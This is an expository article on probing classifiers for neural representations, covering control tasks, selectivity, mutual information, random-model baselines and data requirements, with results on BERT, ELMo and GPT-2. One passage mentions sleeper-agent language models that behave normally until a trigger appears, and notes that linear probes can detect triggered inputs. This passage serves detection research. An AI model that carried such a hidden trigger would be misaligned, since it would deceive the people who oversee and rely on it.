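# Amnesic and information-theoretic probing: testing what neural representations encode and what models use

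## What is a probe, and what is it meant to show?

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network holds in the numbers it computes. Researchers run sentences or images through a trained network, record the numbers at some intermediate point, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the input from those numbers alone. If the probe can tell nouns from verbs in sentences outside its training data, the natural conclusion is that the recorded numbers contain information that distinguishes the two. Probing takes little compute and works on almost any network, and between 2015 and 2018 it became a standard tool in research on language models. Researchers then began to doubt what its results prove, which led to two further lines of work. One uses measures from information theory to express a probe's success in bits. The other, amnesic probing,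 erases a property from the network's numbers and checks whether the network's behaviour changes.

### The networks and the labels

A network that processes text first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer in a stack then computes new vectors from those of the layer below. In most language models, the vector for "bank" comes to depend on whether "river" or "loan" appears nearby. A representation is the vector that a network computes at a given layer for an input or for one of its tokens. None of its numbers has an assigned meaning, so researchers need a probe to read it.

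Early word vectors were static, meaning that each word had the same vector in every sentence. Two networks from 2018, ELMo and BERT, made context-dependent vectors the norm, and many probing experiments use one or the other. ELMo runs recurrent layers over the sentence in both directions and is trained to predict the next word in one direction and the previous word in the other. BERT's main training task is masked word prediction. Training hides about one token in seven, and the network uses the words on both sides to assign a probability to each of the roughly 30,000 entries in its vocabulary. The base version of BERT has twelve layers, each of which represents a token with 768 numbers. Neither network receives grammatical labels in training, so any grammatical information in its vectors is a by-product of learning to predict words.

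Researchers mostly probe for grammatical properties, because linguists have already annotated large collections of text with them. A part-of-speech tag marks a word as, for example, a noun, verb or adjective. A dependency label names the relation between a word and the word it attaches to. In "the dog chased two cats", "dog" attaches to "chased" as its subject and "cats" as its object. Named-entity labels mark names of people, places and organisations, and phrase-boundary labels mark the words that begin or end a phrase such as "two cats". Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used all of these in their experiments on BERT in *Amnesic Probing*.

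### One experiment from start to finish

To probe BERT for parts of speech, Elazar and colleagues freeze its weights and feed it annotated English sentences. For 100,000 randomly chosen tokens, they pair the vector h from BERT's last layer with the token's part-of-speech tag z. They then use ordinary supervised learning on these pairs to predict z from h.

A linear probe computes a score for each tag as a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in h, plus a constant. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, write it as softmax(Wh + b), where W holds the weights, b holds the constants, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. With 12 tags, the probe has 12 × 768 + 12 = 9,228 adjustable numbers. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe adds one or more hidden layers, each with a nonlinear step, between h and the scores. It can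 detect patterns that no weighted sum can, such as a property that holds exactly when two of the numbers have the same sign.

The linear probe gives the right tag for 92.34% of held-out tokens. The first baseline to compare this with is the majority guess, which ignores the vector and always answers with the most common tag. It is right 31.76% of the time. The table gives both figures for all six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested. Its last column, computed from the other two, shows the share of the majority guess's errors that the probe removes.

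| Property | Number of labels | Majority guess | Linear probe | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 12 | 31.76% | 92.34% | 89% |
| Part of speech, fine | 45 | 13.22% | 89.50% | 88% |
| Dependency label | 41 | 11.44% | 76.00% | 73% |
| Named entity | 19 | 86.09% | 93.53% | 53% |
| Phrase start | 2 | 59.25% | 85.12% | 63% |
| Phrase end | 2 | 58.51% | 83.09% | 59% |

The probe is most accurate on named entities, but that is also where it improves least on guessing. Most words are not part of a name, so guessing "not a name" for every word is already right 86% of the time. Accuracy is lowest on dependency labels, where the probe improves on guessing by almost 65 points.

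### What lies behind one accuracy figure

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, sets out a notation that makes the moving parts visible. There is an original model f, which maps an input x to an output ŷ and which somebody trained on an original dataset D_O. At layer l it computes the representation f_l(x). There is a probe g, which maps f_l(x) to a predicted property ẑ, and a probing dataset D_P of inputs with their true labels z. The result of the experiment is

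PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P),

a performance measure, usually accuracy, that depends on all four. People tend to report it as a fact about f.

An earlier study shows how much each of the four can change a probe's accuracy. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (2017), Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues trained translation networks, froze the encoder (the part that reads the source sentence), and trained an MLP probe with one hidden layer to predict part-of-speech tags from its vectors. For an Arabic-to-English encoder, the probe reached 80.31% on a corpus with gold-standard tags and 89.62% on the translation corpus with tags from an automatic tagger. The encoder was the same, so this nine-point gap comes from D_P alone. Changing f by building word vectors from characters raised the gold-tag accuracy to 93.66%. The probe also predicted tags more accurately from first-layer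 vectors than from second-layer vectors, although adding the second layer improved the translations.

Belinkov and colleagues varied D_O by keeping the Arabic sentences fixed and changing the language of the translations. Training on English translations gave the best vectors for tagging Arabic, followed by German and then Hebrew. This seems odd, since English has the simplest word structure of the three, but they suggest that the English system may be the better translator. A network trained only to reproduce its Arabic input did so almost perfectly, but its vectors were worse for tagging. Using a linear probe for g gave similar trends with lower accuracy overall.

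So no single number measures what "the encoder" represents about Arabic parts of speech. Comparisons make sense when only one of the four arguments varies, but in practice more than one often does. Belinkov points out that published models usually differ in both training data and design, so either could explain a difference in probing accuracy.

The majority guess is also a very weak baseline. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) trained probes to predict the tense of a sentence's main verb, with equal numbers of past and present sentences, so that guessing gives 50%. A simple classifier that sees only which words occur, and no neural representation, reached 77.7%, because the other verbs in a sentence tend to share the main verb's tense. A parser had assigned the labels, and a linguist who checked 200 of them found 85% correct, so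 they took 85% as a reasonable upper bound, although a probe that learned the parser's habitual mistakes could in principle exceed it. In a small digit-recognition network, Alain and Bengio found that passing the images through layers with random, untrained weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a probe can score well even if the original model has learned nothing. Control tasks, which give words random labels, are a stricter check on the probe itself.

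### Where probing came from and what early authors concluded

Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, was among the first to evaluate word vectors by training classifiers on them. He objected that people tested the vectors on a narrow set of word-similarity tasks, mainly in English. In 2016 several groups used the same idea under different names. Shi, Padhi and Knight, in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, asked whether a translation network learns the syntax of its source language as a by-product of training. Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, applied simple classifiers to sentence vectors, and Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, did so to test for sentence length, word content and word order.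 Alain and Bengio probed image networks and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system without disturbing it. By 2018 Conneau and colleagues had published a benchmark of ten probing tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences.

They shared the aim of finding out what a sentence vector contains. A vector might do well in sentiment analysis, but that task is so complicated that success gives little idea of what information the vector holds. The answer to a simple question about the sentence's tense or length is easier to interpret.

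Researchers interpreted a probe's success in different ways, as the descriptions Belinkov collects show. Belinkov and colleagues called the probe's accuracy "a proxy to the quality" of the representations. Conneau and colleagues took success to mean that the encoder stores "readable tense information", and Ettinger and colleagues described it in terms of extractability. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) went further in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, where they treated high accuracy as a sign that the network computes the information.

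In an early probing experiment, Hupkes and colleagues trained a recurrent network with a hidden state of only 15 numbers to solve bracketed sums such as (5 − (2 + 3)), reading one symbol at a time. They considered two strategies the network might use: a recursive strategy, which works out each bracket separately and keeps the intermediate results on a stack, and a cumulative strategy, which keeps one running total. Each strategy implies a number that the hidden state should hold after each symbol, and they trained linear probes to predict those numbers from the hidden state. On long expressions, the predictions for the running total had a correlation of 0.95 with the true values, compared with 0.52 for the recursive results. They concluded that the network roughly follows the cumulative strategy.

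Comparing two rival hypotheses gives better evidence than a single high accuracy. The network's output layer also computes the final answer linearly from the same hidden state, so a linear probe is a reasonable approximation of what the network can do with that state. But no one changed the running total inside the network to see whether the answer would change too.

Researchers interpreted low accuracy with similar confidence. Hupkes and colleagues took it to suggest that the hidden state does not represent the information. Adi and colleagues started from the same premise, though they added in brackets that the property may be present but "not encoded in a useful way". Belinkov objects that this literature used words like quality, readability and usability without defining them.

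### Entropy, cross-entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Measuring how much a representation reveals about a property removes some of the vagueness. Information theory has four quantities for this, all in bits when the logarithms are base 2.

Suppose we have 100 tokens, 50 nouns and 50 verbs, and the property Z is whether a token is a noun or a verb. To keep the example simple, the representation R is a single number that is either high or low. R is high for 40 of the nouns and 10 of the verbs, and low for the other 10 nouns and 40 verbs.

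**Entropy** measures uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at R:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

When nouns and verbs are equally common, this entropy is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A word has an 80% chance of being a noun if R is high and an 80% chance of being a verb if R is low. The entropy that remains once R is known, written H(Z | R), is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.722 bits.

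**Mutual information** is the drop in uncertainty:

I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R) ≈ 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits.

The mutual information between the representations R and the labels Z is zero only if R and Z are independent. It depends on their joint distribution and not on any probe, but nobody knows that distribution in a real experiment.

**Cross-entropy** measures the loss a probe actually achieves. If the true probabilities are p and the probe outputs q, the cross-entropy is −Σ p(z) log₂ q(z), an average penalty that grows as the probe gives the correct label less probability. Probes are usually trained to minimise it. Suppose a probe reads R correctly but is overconfident, giving the more likely label 90% when its true probability is 80%. Its cross-entropy is −0.8 log₂ 0.9 − 0.2 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.786 bits.

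**KL divergence** (after Kullback and Leibler) is the price of using q when the truth is p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(z) log₂ (p(z) / q(z)).

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. Cross-entropy is always entropy plus KL divergence; in the example, 0.786 = 0.722 + 0.064. Estimating the mutual information from the overconfident probe's cross-entropy gives 1 − 0.786 = 0.214 bits, which is too low by the 0.064 bits of KL divergence. Accuracy does not distinguish the overconfident probe from a perfectly calibrated one, since both pick the right label 80% of the time. Elazar and colleagues also use KL divergence to measure how much BERT's output changes when they erase a property, by comparing its word probabilities before and after.

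The data processing inequality, a theorem about mutual information, complicates any simple reading of probes. It implies that processing cannot add information, so if layer 2 is computed from layer 1 alone, it has no more mutual information with the label than layer 1 does. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph that may or may not contain a lion. The answer is at most one bit of information, which is already in the pixels, and no later layer can increase it. Yet probing accuracy tends to rise with depth. In ResNet-50, a large image classifier, the error of their linear probes fell from 99% on the input pixels to 31% at the last block of layers. The later layers hold no more information about the image's class than the pixels do, but they hold it in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

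### Present, extractable, used

Because of that result, we need to distinguish two claims that early authors often conflated. A property is *present* in a representation if the representation carries any information about it, meaning I(Z; R) > 0. It is *extractable* if a probe of a stated, limited kind can predict it from the representation. The lion is present in the pixels, but a linear probe can hardly extract it. Presence is a weak claim, since almost everything about a sentence is present in any vector from which the sentence could be reconstructed. Extractability always depends on the kind of probe and the amount of training data.

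The third claim is that the model *uses* the property, meaning that the model's output depends on it. An example from Adi and colleagues shows that a property can be extractable without there being any reason to think it is used. They averaged the word vectors of a sentence and trained a probe to predict the sentence's length from the result. The probe scored between 45% and 65%, against 20.1% for the majority guess, even though averaging would seem to remove information about length. Replacing every word with a random one made little difference. They favour a statistical explanation. The coordinates of word vectors scatter around zero, so averaging more vectors brings the result closer to zero, and an average with a small norm therefore indicates a long sentence. No training objective put this information there, and the probe's success is no evidence that a system built on these vectors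 relies on it.

If a model uses a property, the representation it acts on must contain that property. A linear probe may still fail to find it, because the rest of the network may be nonlinear. Elazar and colleagues write that when a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot be using the information. This seems too strong unless the probe is at least as capable as the layers after the representation. Hupkes and colleagues had noticed that a linear probe could miss what some components of their network carry, because those components affect the output only through a multiplication and a nonlinear step. A more powerful probe might find this information, but it might also find features that the network never uses. In their recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list "not encoded", inferred from low accuracy, and "the model uses it", inferred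 from high accuracy, among the inappropriate conclusions from probing.

What a researcher needs to show depends on the purpose. Barez and colleagues describe work on "sleeper agents", language models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the input. In that work, a simple linear detector separated triggered from normal inputs almost perfectly. If the goal is only to detect triggered inputs, it is enough that the information can be extracted from the representation. Someone who wants to explain why the model behaves as it does has to show that the model uses the information, which requires intervening on the representation and observing the output.

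## Did the probe read the representation or learn the task itself?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so part of its accuracy may come from that training rather than from the representation. Suppose a network assigned each word a random vector and reused it wherever the word appeared. The vectors would not depend on grammar, but a probe could still learn which ones go with "verb" and which with "noun". It would tag new sentences fairly well because the same words keep turning up. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a Stanford NLP Group blog post about a method for detecting this, uses the analogy of a camera. Someone can train a neural network to label a camera's photographs, but that doesn't mean the camera has learned to classify images.

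Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that an expressive enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from vectors that preserve the whole sentence. A probe may also learn distinctions that the representation lacks. For example, if the vectors separate nouns from other words but group verbs and adjectives together, a probe that recognises individual words can memorise which are verbs and which are adjectives. Its high accuracy will then hide the fact that the network never made the distinction.

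### Untrained networks as a baseline

One way to find out how much the probe contributes is to give it vectors from an untrained network. Zhang and Bowman (2018) did this in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, using LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network. They compared LSTMs trained on translation, next-word prediction and two other tasks with an LSTM that had random starting weights. Their probe, an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, predicted either one of 45 part-of-speech tags for each word of Wall Street Journal text or one of 1,327 "supertags", which also specify how a word combines with its neighbours. They repeated the experiment with 1% of the labelled sentences, about 400. The table shows accuracy for the best layer of each network.

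| Source of the prediction | Tags, all labels | Tags, 1% of labels | Supertags, all labels | Supertags, 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the best language model | 96.9% | 94.8% | 93.1% | 83.9% |
| Probe on the untrained LSTM | 93.7% | 74.5% | 85.4% | 60.9% |
| Each word's most frequent label | 89.9% | 81.8% | 71.6% | 62.3% |

With all the labels, the untrained network comes within about three points of the trained one on part-of-speech tags. The bottom row is a plain lookup table, and it gets 90%, so most of this task requires only knowing the word. The untrained network beats the lookup table because its layers mix neighbouring words into each vector. The mixing follows no linguistic pattern, but it is the same every time. Zhang and Bowman suggest that a probe with many examples can therefore memorise configurations of words along with their tags. 400 sentences contain too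 few of these configurations, and the accuracy of the probe on the untrained network falls below that of the lookup table.

Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training probes to predict the word a fixed number of positions away from the current one. The probes did better on the untrained LSTM than on any of the trained ones. The trained networks' advantage on tags therefore cannot come from encoding the neighbouring words better, and they conclude that training produces syntactic features.

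The baseline also casts doubt on whether training produced the difference between layers that Belinkov and colleagues found. Zhang and Bowman found the same advantage for the first layer in the untrained LSTM, where the first layer reached 93.7% and the second 90.5%. They suggest that the advantage comes from the design of deep LSTMs and not necessarily from anything the networks learn.

The amount of labelled data can even reverse a comparison. Networks trained to reproduce their input sentence gave worse tagging results than the untrained LSTM when the probe had all the labels, but better results when it had 1% of them. A random-model baseline is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much data the probe had. The baseline shows what training added to the network, but not how well the probe could do on the trained vectors by memorising.

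### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang's solution was to give the probe a second task that no network could have learned beforehand. For part-of-speech tagging, they start with the vocabulary, the set of all distinct words in the corpus. Each distinct word is a word type, and each of its occurrences is a token. For every word type v they draw one label C(v) at random from the 45 tags, using the real tags' frequencies so that common tags stay common. They then relabel the whole corpus, so that a sentence with words x₁, …, x_T gets the labels

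C(x₁), C(x₂), …, C(x_T).

If "dog" is randomly assigned the label "adverb", it keeps that label in every sentence of the training and test data. The same kind of probe is then trained on the same vectors with the new labels.

Hewitt and Liang call the two properties structure and randomness. Randomness means that the labels have nothing to do with language, so the network being probed cannot have learned them in training. Structure means that a word type always keeps its label. Without structure, each test label would be drawn at random separately, and no probe could do better than guessing. With both properties, a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and recalling its label. Even a probe that memorised every training label would score below 100%, because some test words never occur in the training data and it can only guess their labels.

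A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A selective probe does well on real tags and badly on random ones.

Their second control task is for dependency edges. In the real task, the probe predicts each word's parent, the word it attaches to. In "the dog chased two cats", the parent of "dog" is "chased". The control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. These rules work for sentences of any length, whereas a fixed position might not exist in a short sentence. If "dog" is assigned the last rule, its parent is "cats" in this sentence and the final word in any other. The resulting edges rarely form a proper tree, but this does not matter because the probe predicts each word's parent separately.

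### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang trained several kinds of probe on the first layer of ELMo, using nearly 40,000 sentences. These included MLP-1, which has one hidden layer, and MLP-2, which has two. They also limited the probes in various ways, such as shrinking the hidden layers from 1,000 units to 10 or using dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs and hidden units during training. The equivalent of a smaller hidden layer for a linear probe is a rank limit of 10, which makes it compress each vector to ten numbers before scoring the tags.

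| Probe | Setting | Real tags | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | Dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear | Rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP-1 | Default, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP-1 | Dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP-1 | 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| MLP-2 | Default, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| MLP-2 | Dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
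| MLP-2 | 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

All nine probes score within half a point of each other on real tags, but their accuracy on the control task's random labels ranges from 64% to 94%. A standard MLP learns an arbitrary assignment of labels to words almost as well as it learns English parts of speech. Linear probes also reach 71% on the random labels, far above chance. Most of MLP-1's hidden units are unnecessary for the real task, since reducing them from 1,000 to 10 lowers its accuracy by a tenth of a point on real tags and by twelve points on the control task.

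Dropout was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time. It made linear probes more selective, but on part-of-speech tagging it made MLPs slightly less selective. Dropout is meant to stop a classifier from learning quirks of the training set that fail on new data, but a word's memorised label still works on new data, because the same word comes back in the test set with the same label. Training on fewer sentences did help with part-of-speech tagging, where the probe needs fewer examples to learn the real tags than the random ones.

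The results for dependency edges are less favourable to simple probes. Here the linear probe is replaced by a bilinear one, which scores each pair of words by multiplying their vectors through a single weight matrix. With default settings, it finds 89.0% of the real parents and 82.4% of the control ones, a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives 16.7 for this probe without regularisation, but the results table lists that figure for the probe with dropout.) MLP-1 finds 92.3% of the real parents and 93.0% of the control ones, so its selectivity is negative. A penalty on large weights raises its selectivity to 6.2 but lowers its accuracy on the real task by about two points. MLPs remained the most accurate probes of dependency edges even after this kind of tuning, so Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's syntactic information, and that an MLP can be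 the better choice.

The control task measures how well a probe can memorise when it has no alternative. On real tags, the probe may have an easier method than memorising, and we can't tell from the control accuracy how often it uses that method. The selectivity of 26.0 therefore shouldn't be treated as the part of the 97.2 that comes from the representation.

### Which layer is better?

Several studies had found that probes predict parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same with a linear probe, which was 97.2% accurate on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. But the probe's selectivity was lower on the first layer, at 26.0 against 31.4. They suggest that it is easier to tell which word a vector stands for in the first layer, because that layer is closer to the input, and that the probe uses this to gain its extra 0.6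 points.

Hewitt and Liang also ran the probes on an untrained network that takes ELMo's context-free word vectors as input. MLP-1 reached 97.1% accuracy on this network and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, so the random-model baseline alone gives no evidence that the second layer learned anything about parts of speech. However, MLP-1's selectivity is only 1.6 on the untrained network, compared with 8.8 on the second layer. They conclude that a probe on the second layer has less access to word identity, so its accuracy must come from something that ELMo learned.

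This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they measured how well the probes can memorise, not how much they actually do. The blog post rightly claims only that the result reopens the question of which layer is better. Hewitt and Liang also describe selectivity as consistently higher on the second layer across all probes, but their bilinear dependency probe is an exception, with a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

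### Should a probe be bad at memorising?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probing needs controlled baselines but object to the way control tasks provide them. Their first complaint is that the tasks look nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, and a large part of tagging is deciding which. In a control task it has one label for ever, so context is irrelevant. The ideal solution needs no learned parameters at all: look the word up in the training data and, if it is not there, answer with the most common label. The accuracy of this lookup table is

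1 − (share of test tokens whose word is new) × (error rate of the majority guess).

Selecting probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues ask why memorising should count against a probe, when learning a language involves memorising many words.

Pimentel and colleagues also reinterpret Hewitt and Liang's comparison of the errors made by MLP-1 and the linear probe. MLP-1 often mistook singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, for plurals. Hewitt and Liang guessed that the MLP detects "looks plural" and "is a name" separately and combines them into a distinction that the network itself may not draw. Pimentel and colleagues answer that complex probes make fewer errors overall, so a researcher who uses a simpler one will misjudge the representation more often. Hewitt and Liang's results partly support this answer,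 since MLP-1 was considerably better than the linear probe at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment".

This reflects a disagreement about what probing is for. Pimentel and colleagues treat it as estimating mutual information. On that view, the best probe is the most accurate one, and it is a false dichotomy to ask whether the representation encodes a property or the probe learned it. That seems right if the question is whether the property is present. Hewitt and Liang's worry makes sense only for the stronger claim that the network has organised its vectors around the property, since a powerful probe can succeed whether or not it has.

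### Changing the labels or changing the vectors

Pimentel and colleagues proposed a different baseline, control functions, which keep the labels unchanged but replace the representation with a version that has lost some of its information. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that control functions and control tasks are nearly equivalent, and that the distinction between reading the representation and learning the task is valid after all.

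Their starting point is the split of a probe's cross-entropy loss into entropy and KL divergence. Writing the entropy that remains once R is known as H(Z) − I(Z; R) gives

loss = H(Z) − I(Z; R) + D(p ‖ q).

Zhu and Rudzicz point out that a low loss can come from high mutual information, which is a property of the representation, or from low KL divergence between the true probabilities p and the probe's probabilities q, which is a property of the probe. They identify these with the two possible answers to Hewitt and Liang's question.

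KL divergence is never negative, so no probe's loss can fall below H(Z) − I(Z; R). Even a probe that uses all the information in the representation cannot add any. The equation also shows that comparisons between layers are ambiguous, because a layer that gives a lower loss may hold more information or may just be easier for the probe to fit.

For the comparison of the two methods, let C be the control label and q_C the probe trained to predict it. Subtracting the real task's loss from the control task's gives

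I(Z; R) − I(C; R) + D(p_C ‖ q_C) − D(p ‖ q) + constant.

Zhu and Rudzicz assume that control labels are independent of the representation, so that I(C; R) is zero. This leaves the mutual information we want plus an error made up of a constant and the difference between two KL divergences. For control functions, the error is also a difference between two KL divergences. The error is small in both cases if the probe fits the real data and the control data about equally well, but nobody can check this because the true distributions are unknown.

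The independence assumption does not hold for Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. The labels depend on the word, and the vectors encode the word, which is why a linear probe gets 71% of the labels right. The argument can still hold if the goal is to choose a probe for one fixed representation, because I(C; R) is then the same for every probe and does not affect the ranking. But I(C; R) can differ between layers or networks, so it can affect comparisons between them.

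Their experiment gives weaker support than they claim. They trained probes for parts of speech on a multilingual version of BERT in English, French and Spanish, with over 10,000 settings, and ranked the settings by each method. The rank correlation between selectivity and the control-function measure was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Zhu and Rudzicz describe the two as highly correlated because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single method have similar correlations with each other, but those are just as low, between 0.06 and 0.18. The two methods lead to similar rules of thumb, such as preferring smaller probes and a light penalty on large weights, but correlations this low give little reason to expect both methods to pick the same probe.

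### When the two baselines disagree

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) reported a more serious problem for control tasks. They wanted to probe without a separate classifier, so they gave the language model GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word in question and took its next-token prediction as the label. They froze GPT-2's weights and trained only a prefix, a series of up to 200 vectors placed before the text to steer the model towards the task. They compared this method with an MLP and a linear probe, on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights.

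| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Control labels, trained GPT-2 | Control labels, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 13.1% | 74.5% | 7.7% |
| MLP | 94.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Linear | 89.6% | 38.8% | 48.8% | 35.8% |

On the random network, prompting barely beats the majority guess of 12.6%, which suggests that it learns almost nothing about the task by itself. The control task gives the opposite ranking. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained network, at 19.8 compared with 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear probe, so it appears to be the method most prone to learning the task itself.

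Li and colleagues trace the contradiction to the assumption behind control tasks that, because the labels are random, success must be due to the probe alone. Control accuracy drops for all three methods when the network's weights are random, and for prompting it falls from 74.5% to 7.7%. If success were due to the probe alone, accuracy would be about the same on any network. Although the labels are arbitrary, a probe still has to identify each word, and a trained network can make that much easier, so control accuracy, like ordinary probing accuracy, depends on both the probe and the representation.

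Neither ranking is simply correct. A prefix works by changing what happens inside GPT-2, so the trained network does part of the memorising, and a network with random weights has no useful computation for the prefix to steer. The random-model baseline also has a weakness, because it varies greatly between networks. Zhang and Bowman's MLP tagged 93.7% of words correctly from an untrained LSTM, while the MLP here tagged 47.9% from a random GPT-2. The datasets and training schedules also differed, but a gap this large means that beating a random network can be a hard test or an easy one.

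### Controls for other kinds of data

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks rely on words that recur. They do not work for properties of whole sentences, because few sentences occur twice and memorising a random label for one sentence does not help with the next. Aduah and Meyer (2025) faced this limit in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, where they probed seven language models in six languages. They used a standard control task for part-of-speech tagging, but for classifying news articles by topic they compared their probes with probes on an untrained LSTM. A named entity can span several words, which makes it unclear what should receive the random label, so for named entities they measured the improvement over the same models with random weights.

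Comparing their selectivity figures across languages requires care. With the smaller version of XLM-R, a model trained on 100 languages, selectivity at the best layer was 36.3 for isiXhosa, 19.2 for Luganda, 16.4 for Swahili and 6.0 for Igbo. Selectivity was higher for Luganda than for Swahili, even though Swahili has by far the most text available of the four and the model saw no Luganda in training. Vocabulary may explain part of this pattern. IsiXhosa builds long words out of many parts, so more of the words in a test set are likely to be new. This lowers the highest possible score on the control task and raises selectivity regardless of what the model has learned. Comparing models on the same language avoids this problem. For isiXhosa, selectivity was 38.2 for the larger XLM-R and 43.1 for a version with further training on isiXhosa and three related languages, which is reasonable evidence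 that the extra training helped.

The idea behind control tasks can also be applied to things other than words. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They copied the representation of a single token from the written reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the representation "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" if it did not. A linear probe had to predict this label from the representation alone.

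A probe could score well here just by detecting how far along the reasoning a token is, because earlier work had found that representations from early in the reasoning are more likely to rescue the answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore built two controls based on position. In the first, each position gets one random label, shared by all questions in a task, just as each word type gets one in Hewitt and Liang's control. A probe can learn these labels only by detecting the position. In the second, they keep the real labels but shuffle them among representations at the same position. This preserves each position's success rate, so position still helps a probe predict the labels, but nothing else in the representation does.

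They score each probe by the probability that it ranks a random recovering representation above a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over 25 reasoning tasks, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.84 on the real labels, 0.62 on the fixed random labels and 0.55 on the shuffled ones. For Qwen 2.5 7B the figures were 0.80, 0.60 and 0.53. The real probe beat the shuffled control on every task for both models, though by only 0.04 on Qwen's weakest task, which involves judging causes. Position therefore explains little of the probes' success. But neither control addresses the shortcut that worried Hewitt and Liang. Two representations at the same position usually belong to different words, so if some kinds of word, such as numbers, recover the answer more often than others, a probe could do well just by recognising the word.

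## Did the probe find the property or something correlated with it?

A probe can detect a feature that is present in the representation but is not the property the researcher meant to test. The probe's labels come from a finite dataset, where the property tends to occur with particular words, sentence lengths, positions or topics. Any feature that predicts the labels can reduce the training loss, so the probe may learn one of these instead, and the researcher may then mistake it for the property.

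Suppose someone collects 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, and 980 of the harmful ones are questions while 980 of the harmless ones are instructions. A probe that detects only questions would label 98% of the requests correctly. It would also score about 98% on a randomly held-out fifth of the requests, because the same pattern holds there. This probe and one that detects harm would disagree on only 2% of the requests, and collecting more requests in the same way would not change that share. On data from a source where most harmful requests are instructions and most harmless ones are questions, the question probe would do worse than chance.

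### Datasets, properties and sample size

Belinkov points out that researchers want to know about a task, such as recognising harmful requests, but can only train and test on a dataset that represents the task imperfectly. This helps to explain why a probe can find something correlated with a property instead of the property itself. The problem applies to the original model's training data as well as to the probing data. He wrote in 2021 that few people had studied how the size and composition of a probing dataset affect the results.

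Belinkov also points out that a researcher has to choose the property in advance. This limits probing to properties that somebody has annotated, often only in English, and that the researcher already expects to matter. It also makes confounds easy to miss, since nobody trains a probe for "phrased as a question" unless they already suspect that it matters. Belinkov mentions that Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) tried to loosen this restriction by learning clusters of representations that were useful for predicting a property. Some clusters matched known categories, such as whether something is a person, and others matched nothing in the usual annotations.

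Collecting more data solves a different problem. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, ask how many examples a researcher needs to compare two probing set-ups, such as the same probe on BERT and on GloVe, an older set of static word vectors. A small pilot study gives a rough accuracy gap between the two. They then look for a number of training examples n that makes a theoretical bound on the probe's error no larger than half that gap:

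√(2 ln(2|F| / δ) / n) ≤ gap / 2.

Here |F| is the number of different probes that training could produce, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, set to 10⁻⁸. For predicting tense from BERT and GloVe, the formula requires between 158,000 and 4.6 million training sentences, depending on the pilot. In direct tests of smaller samples, 16,384 training sentences and 4,096 test sentences were enough to detect the difference at least 80% of the time.

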